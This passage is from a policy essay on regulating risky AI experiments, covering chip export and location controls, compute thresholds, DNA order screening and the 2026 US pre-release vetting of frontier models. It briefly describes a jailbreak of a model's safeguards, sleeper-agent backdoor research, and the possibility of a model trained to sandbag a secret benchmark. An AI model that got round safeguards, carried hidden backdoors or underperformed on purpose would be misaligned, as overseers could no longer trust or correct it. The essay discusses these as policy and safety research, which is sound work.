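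The second attempt has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or about twenty other places. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That is low by the standards of frontier training, since 750 H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

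The rule places a small burden of proof on the exporter, who has to find out about the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing time fell outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. That bill has passed only the House. Even if the rule is lawful, it does not apply to an American laboratory that rents 30,000 chips in Texas, because it is meant to keep computing power from China and does not address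 whether an experiment is safe.

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American developers report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The rule would have applied to clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. The reports would have given officials time to ask for a safety case before a run began, though they would have needed another law to require one. But the proposal relied on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

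### Finding out where chips are and what they are doing

Smugglers can defeat any system based on sales records. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A single shipment can contain as many as 10,000 chips.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply, which includes cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the method is hard to fool unless somebody copies the secret key that identifies the chip.

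Lau and colleagues report that engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, and that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips that leave the United States. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

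A chip in the right place may still be running a dangerous experiment. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes monitoring that would distinguish training a model from using one, ideally while revealing little about the owner's business. Barnett admits that owners might find ways around it. If governments stopped trusting the monitors, he writes, they could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but it would also end all the legitimate work on those chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so he is prepared to consider measures that most governments would refuse.

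### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Even a perfectly enforced threshold weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations takes *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. If the law applies at 10²⁶ operations and the amount needed falls threefold each year, then after two years a company could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a ninth of the threshold.

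A common estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls threefold each year, but nobody knows the rate well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year.

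The best current estimate is probably higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed that the amount of computation needed falls about tenfold a year, counting the later stages of training as well as the first. His 80 per cent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and a model can do well on a benchmark without being equally useful elsewhere. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even faster rate.

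The choice of rate matters a great deal for a regulator. The table starts from an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today and uses the same H100 speed as before.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

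At Ho's central guess, the run would need fewer than half the chips that trigger the new export rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the price of the same chip performance also falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold fall each year in the computation needed, that would cut the cost of a $100 million run to under $7 million in two years.

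A small laboratory may not benefit as much as these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes in how developers build and train models account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help large runs much more than small ones. But the estimate relies on experiments far smaller than any commercial run. Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and some of that data comes from existing models, which smaller developers can often use.

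The amount of computation used to train a model has already proved an unreliable guide to its ability. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5.

### A threshold that can only rise

A regulator can keep up with this trend only if it may lower the threshold. Under the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. They must review it at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted. The bill requires them to consider improvements in efficiency, but those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

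The sponsors had reason to allow increases, because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year, including some whose models are by then unremarkable. But if a dangerous ability became available at a ninth of the threshold, only Congress could respond. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold in either direction and apply the stricter duties to a model that falls below it.

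The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties also depend on a company's revenue and spending. A more efficient developer spends less, so it may avoid those duties even if its model is above the computing threshold. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), Representative Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would lower the spending threshold to $5 billion over three years. Kasanmascheff mentions no revenue test, so the hypothetical laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would apparently need an assessor. The Commerce Department would also assign assessors once enough were licensed, which would bring the bill closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. The full text is not public, so it is unclear whether officials could lower the computing threshold.

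Researchers disagree about where to set a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four specify numbers, and their limits for banning training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell threefold each year, it would take more than six years to fall a thousandfold, the difference between the lowest and highest limits.

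### Computation the threshold does not count

Early thresholds focused on the first stage of training. Brundage and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and running models for users have since become more important uses of computing power. The FRONTIER Act includes reinforcement learning and other later training in its total, but leaves out the computing power used to run models for users. The European, British and revoked American schemes that Ansari (2026) examined in *Beyond Training* also leave it out.

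This omission matters because a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model did much more computation when used. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold gap would equal two years of progress at Ho's central guess.

Regulators could monitor use as well as training. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing so and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15, but that none was adequate against a capable government running the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

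Developers may also get better at training one model across many sites, each too small to attract attention. To guard against this, the November export rule counts linked data centres together. Barnett suggests further limiting the size of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, though he concedes that competent adversaries might hide the traffic.

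He also thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research on more efficient training. Regulators would then have to look for individual researchers, which chip controls were supposed to make unnecessary.

Controls on chips are weakest for experiments on existing models. A model may need 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run. In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test with models it had already trained, so a cloud provider watching for large training runs would have had no reason to stop the test.

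### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. Requiring sellers by law to screen orders would protect against dangerous orders from any buyer, including privately funded laboratories and people working at home.

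At the start of 2026, US law did not require DNA sellers to screen orders, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). Many leading companies screen anyway (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). Under a 2024 federal framework, grant holders were told to buy from sellers that screen, and Executive Order 14292 called for a stricter replacement. The government issued new screening rules in 2026, but without a statute they are easiest to enforce against people who spend federal money. A privately funded buyer can look for a seller with less strict screening.

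Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on 29 January 2026 that would close this gap. It would direct the Commerce Department to make sellers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would also cover companies that make DNA synthesis machines. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists audits of sellers and civil penalties of up to $750,000 for companies. As of May the bill had not advanced since its introduction, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it becomes law.

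Published tests suggest that the audits would be essential. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and that 36 supplied them. Some of those 36 screened their orders, so a law that only required screening would not have been enough.

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that software that screens DNA orders missed many versions of dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been harmful. Still, the makers fixed much of the weakness quickly, which is encouraging. A regulator could keep finding such weaknesses by sending sellers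 its own disguised orders.

### Which input is easier to control?

| | Advanced AI chips | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A handful of makers; more cloud providers | Dozens of sellers in many countries |
| Substitutes | More efficient training; older or smuggled chips | Desktop synthesis machines; natural samples |
| Ease of detection | Good for large data centres, poor for small clusters | Poor, since a sample fits in an envelope |
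| What an order reveals | How much computation the buyer wants | What the buyer wants to make |

Chips have the advantage in the first three rows. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. A new competitor would probably need many years to match them. There are many more DNA sellers, and a buyer refused by one can try another.

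A DNA sequence can show that an order is dangerous, while an order for 30,000 chips looks the same whether the customer plans to train a hacking model or forecast the weather. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold only to decide when to ask for a safety case, but DNA screening can prevent some dangerous work by itself.

DNA screening covers only work that requires ordering synthetic DNA. A company that already holds a bird flu virus could alter it without placing such an order. The laboratory in Reedley bought whole pathogens from ordinary suppliers.

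### Privacy, concentration and cost

Some security specialists fear that a chip that reports its location will give hackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the idea with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the police that the US government promoted in the 1990s. A researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and it was never widely adopted. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require them, so a chip maker could still add one. A better reply is that checking a chip's location by timing its responses doesn't require any power to disable it.

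Monitoring the training of AI models raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring their use. A cloud provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can estimate the size of a training run from those numbers without looking at the data. Monitoring what people ask a model is much more intrusive, because their questions may reveal medical problems or business plans. DNA sellers need to see their customers' unpublished designs to fill orders, but a system that compared orders across sellers would have to protect those designs from competitors.

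Identity checks could strengthen companies that are already powerful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers and also build or finance AI models. If they had to judge safety cases, they would have the same conflict of interest as any reviewer from a rival company. A law could avoid this by having developers apply directly to the regulator, so that the provider checks only a licence number.

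The effect on small suppliers depends on how widely lawmakers draw the rule. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, points out that the 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have covered services such as domain name resolution, which has nothing to do with training AI. Most members of the i2Coalition, a trade group, are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). A rule that applied only at several hundred advanced chips or more would exempt nearly all of them.

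Chip makers have a similar complaint about location checks, which the Semiconductor Industry Association called "complex, costly, and unproven". *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that Nvidia has developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, which makes the complaint less convincing.

Checking cloud customers will take more work if training keeps getting more efficient. Checking everyone who rents 30,000 chips means checking a few large companies, most of which the regulator already knows. If the threshold had to fall to 300 chips, many universities and start-ups would need approval too, and if it fell to nine, so would small businesses and hobbyists.

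## What does a proof requirement cost, and whom does it hold back?

The drawbacks of a proof requirement include delay, lost research and having to seek approval for harmless projects. The nearest thing to a trial of such a rule in AI took place in the United States in the summer of 2026, when the government began to vet new models before their release. Officials were vetting products, not experiments, but the episode shows what can happen when companies need permission and there is no written procedure for getting it.

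### From an executive order to a secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order described this access as voluntary and stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence.

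On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Quartz (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

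The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one working attack in the report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more innocent programming requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the models back the next day, after 19 days without them.

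Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The general release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

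The administration finished its framework for future reviews at the start of August and chose to keep it private. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. Even the companies that officials briefed could not scan or photograph the document.

### Who had to show what

| Measure | What the company had to do | What it knew about the test | How long it lasted |
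|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Satisfy officials after the ban had begun | No written details of the threat | 19 days without public access |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | Satisfy several agencies before general release | No published standard | 13 days of limited access |
| August framework | Submit a covered model, if it chose to | Broad terms without definitions | Up to 30 days |

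The Commerce Department based its order partly on a rule about an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that there were facts to support that finding, but that it knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The order effectively put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials before its service could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later described what was in effect a licensing process, writing that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*).

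The August framework did not make the test much clearer. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition. A second *Scoop* from Axios (2026), published on 9 September, quotes a source who summed up the definition as "you know what I mean".

The framework would do little about dangerous experiments. Officials asked companies for models as close to release as possible, by which time most of the research is over. A company would have no reason to submit a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

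Two parts of the episode did affect research. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working with either model, and officials took two weeks to exempt them for Mythos 5. The framework also requires a company to limit its own staff's access to a model during the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that earlier proposals had often neglected such internal use.

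The lack of a known test would be a worse problem for a rule on experiments than for a rule on releases. A company seeking to release a model can at least give it to officials to attack. Before a training run, there is no model to test, so the applicant can offer only a written argument and needs to know what it must establish.

### Licensing without published criteria

Hyperdimensional called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. The newsletter was too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard, since officials allowed the release of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, before they had finished the framework. But the next company could learn little from these decisions about what it would have to do. The Commerce Department has often sent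 private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that the department published neither its reasons nor its legal basis here. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 9 September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish the framework for testing AI models. In their letter, posted by ARI (2026), they accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for security reasons. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government was by then also facing a lawsuit over how little it had disclosed about its tests. CBS News' *White House framework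 for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

Defenders can fairly say that the government had to act quickly. In the first month of testing with the original Mythos, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. If criminals had got a similar model first, they could have used such flaws before anyone fixed them.

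There is also a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would interest foreign spies. Semafor's *View* suggests a less flattering explanation for the wider secrecy: nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe, so there isn't much to hide. On this view, the reviews mainly give the government a head start in learning what a new model can do. That may be worth having, but it would justify early access to a model much better than holding back its release.

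None of this is a reason to keep a company from knowing whether a rule covers it, how long a review can take or how to challenge the result. De Mooy made this point in August by comparing AI with encryption. For decades, the government published the key length at which a product needed an export licence but kept its methods of assessing products classified.

### Public thresholds, deadlines, reasons and appeal

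De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and what evidence it needs, so that a developer can predict before the end of a training run whether its model will qualify. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as approval with conditions or a limited delay for more evidence, and give written reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority. The government would also report each year how many models it reviewed and how long it took, and explain how it chose the roughly 100 organisations that had early access by August.

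Anthropic had asked for something similar. In an essay reported by Turan (2026), two days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests. When officials used such a power against Anthropic, the company objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. The two positions are consistent, though a company in a dispute will nearly always find the process unfair.

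Part of a public standard already exists in draft, as a scale Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much extra ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on extra ability, because weaker models could do the same work. The order might still have been reasonable as a precaution for a day or two, but 19 days would have been hard to defend.

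The most doubtful part of De Mooy's proposal is that a model could be released once the time for review ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power. This would protect companies from endless review, but it would also let a developer release a model when the evidence of its safety was inconclusive, which a proof requirement is meant to prevent. American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA stepped in. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer for thalidomide, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Congress abolished the default in 1962.

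For dangerous experiments, a better rule would set a deadline for the reviewers but keep the work on hold if they missed it. The case could then go straight to a judge or a senior official, who would have to decide within days.

Deadlines can make reviews less reliable. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed the data, and the study included few withdrawals. But reviewers in a hurry plausibly miss things, and an AI reviewer with 30 days would have much less time than the FDA's reviewers had.

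### What delay costs

Hyperdimensional points out that an AI developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before its rivals catch up. If that period lasts six months, the 19-day shutdown used up about a tenth of it, and a full 30-day review would use about a sixth. Drug companies wait far longer, but since 1984 Congress has let them recover up to five years of the patent life they lose to trials and review. Similar compensation would do little for an AI company, because its model goes out of date long before a patent would expire.

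Customers also lose access to models. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to switch off. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objected that limited access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. A review meant to prevent hacking can therefore leave some software vulnerable for longer.

The best numbers on how delay affects the public come from drugs. Companies had previously only had to show that a new drug was safe, but the 1962 law also made them prove that it worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16, and concluded that patients were worse off. But that drop may overstate what patients lost. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that it had approved under the previous law, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

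A later change allowed a more direct estimate of the harm from slow review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Review times roughly halved. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients had gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner, and had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that later proved unsafe.

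This is strong evidence that delay can kill people. It also helps the case for a proof requirement, because drug companies still had to prove as much as before, and the FDA had enough staff to read the evidence sooner. An AI regulator with the budget of the American testing centre could not do the same.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Writing a safety case costs a small company roughly as much as it costs a large one. Suppose the writing and the review together cost $12 million a year. That would be a very small share of a leading developer's budget, but 12 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year.

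The 1962 drug law seems to have hurt small companies more than large ones. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that it had sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while large ones lost little and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. An established AI company might support a strict rule partly because it can afford to comply.

Ethics review shows that much of the burden can be paperwork. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described submitting one low-risk study of medical care to the review boards of 43 American veterans' clinics. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 demanded a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the applications. Since 2020, federal rules have mostly required a single board to review a study at many sites, which removes the repetition without weakening the standard.

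Secrecy adds to the burden. Semafor reports that companies outside the August briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about the process. The framework exempts open-weight models, but Nolan found that some of the smaller developers that publish them fear the exemption will put them at a disadvantage, because customers may prefer a closed model if they think the government has approved it.

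Regulators can spare small companies some of the cost. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a major new drug application but waives the fee for a small company's first one. Small firms now originate more than half of new American drugs, though they often sell or license them to bigger companies, which finish the trials. A proof requirement doesn't have to close a field to newcomers. But a fee waiver is safer than an exemption from review, because a model that escaped from a small laboratory would do as much damage as one that escaped from a large laboratory.

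### Safety research that needs dangerous models

A strict rule would hold back some safety research. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A rule against training deceptive models would have prohibited the experiment. Hyperdimensional similarly argues that developers can fully test safeguards only by letting large numbers of people use them.

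A well-known case in medicine shows how a rule meant to protect people can interrupt work that protects them. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, persuaded intensive care units across Michigan to follow a five-step checklist, including hand-washing, when inserting tubes into patients' veins. Within three months, the typical unit's rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of use to zero. In 2007 the federal office that oversees research on people decided that the project should have gone through fuller ethics review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data. The office relented early the next year after a public outcry. The pauses in gain-of-function research also held up studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis.

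Exempting safety research from the proof requirement would be a mistake, because a good purpose does not make an experiment any better contained. The hacking tests that went wrong at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute were themselves safety evaluations.

Basing the exemption on the size of the possible harm would be safer. Researchers can study many kinds of deception in small models that could do little damage if they escaped, and such work should need no approval. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones, so some safety research will still need the most dangerous systems. Reviewers could consider those projects first. If a law makes developers wait before using a new model to build its successors, as Amodei proposes, safety researchers could study the model during the wait.

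### Which mistakes regulators get blamed for

Regulators can expect headlines and hearings if they approve something harmful, but they usually hear little if they block something useful, because the people it would have helped don't know they missed out. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

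Officials who are blamed less for lost benefits than for harm have a reason to demand stronger proof of safety. Suppose wrongly allowing an experiment would do 999 times as much harm as wrongly stopping it. An official who counts both mistakes fully should allow the work if the chance of that harm is below 1 in 1,000. If the official is blamed for all of the harm but only a tenth of the lost benefits, the safest course for the official's career is to demand a chance below about 1 in 10,000, which makes the standard about ten times stricter without any change in the law.

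Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did a much fuller version of this calculation for drug trials. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that patients would do best with a limit of about 24 to 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best limit was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. So the FDA was too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. An AI regulator that used one standard for every experiment would probably make both mistakes.

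Nuclear power may be the most harmful example of undue caution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. Wherever safety rules made reactors too expensive to build, some people died from coal smoke, and nobody blamed the nuclear regulator. It is hard to say how many, partly because safety rules were not the only reason costs rose. A 2020 study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the cost of a reactor's containment building had more than doubled since 1976, partly because of safety rules and partly because productivity on building sites fell.

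American AI officials have so far faced at least as much pressure in the other direction. According to CBS News, Trump called off the first signing of his executive order because he didn't want to slow innovation. The version he signed cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, one of his advisers, warned that too much testing could delay new models. Blame for lost benefits is also easier to assign in AI than in medicine, because the companies that lose money are few, rich and close to the White House. After a disaster the pressure could reverse within days, and officials without written criteria would have nothing to hold them to a consistent standard.

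### What a voluntary delay buys

Companies can also choose to delay their own work. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks needed no regulator and held up nobody else's work. But in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length.

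The figure comes from a model of AI progress and is far from certain, but we would expect it to be small because Anthropic's competitors are still training and its own smaller experiments continue. Postponing dangerous capabilities was also only one purpose of the delay, which gave the company time to fix thousands of security problems. Those repairs are worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive as soon as they would have without the delay.

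If a binding rule imposed the same six-week delay on every leading developer at once, each would lose sales but none would fall behind the others, and dangerous capabilities might arrive several weeks later instead of a few days later. The gain would be smaller if the rule did not cover developers abroad. The rule would also delay companies whose next model was safe, so it would need some way for them to prove that and resume work.
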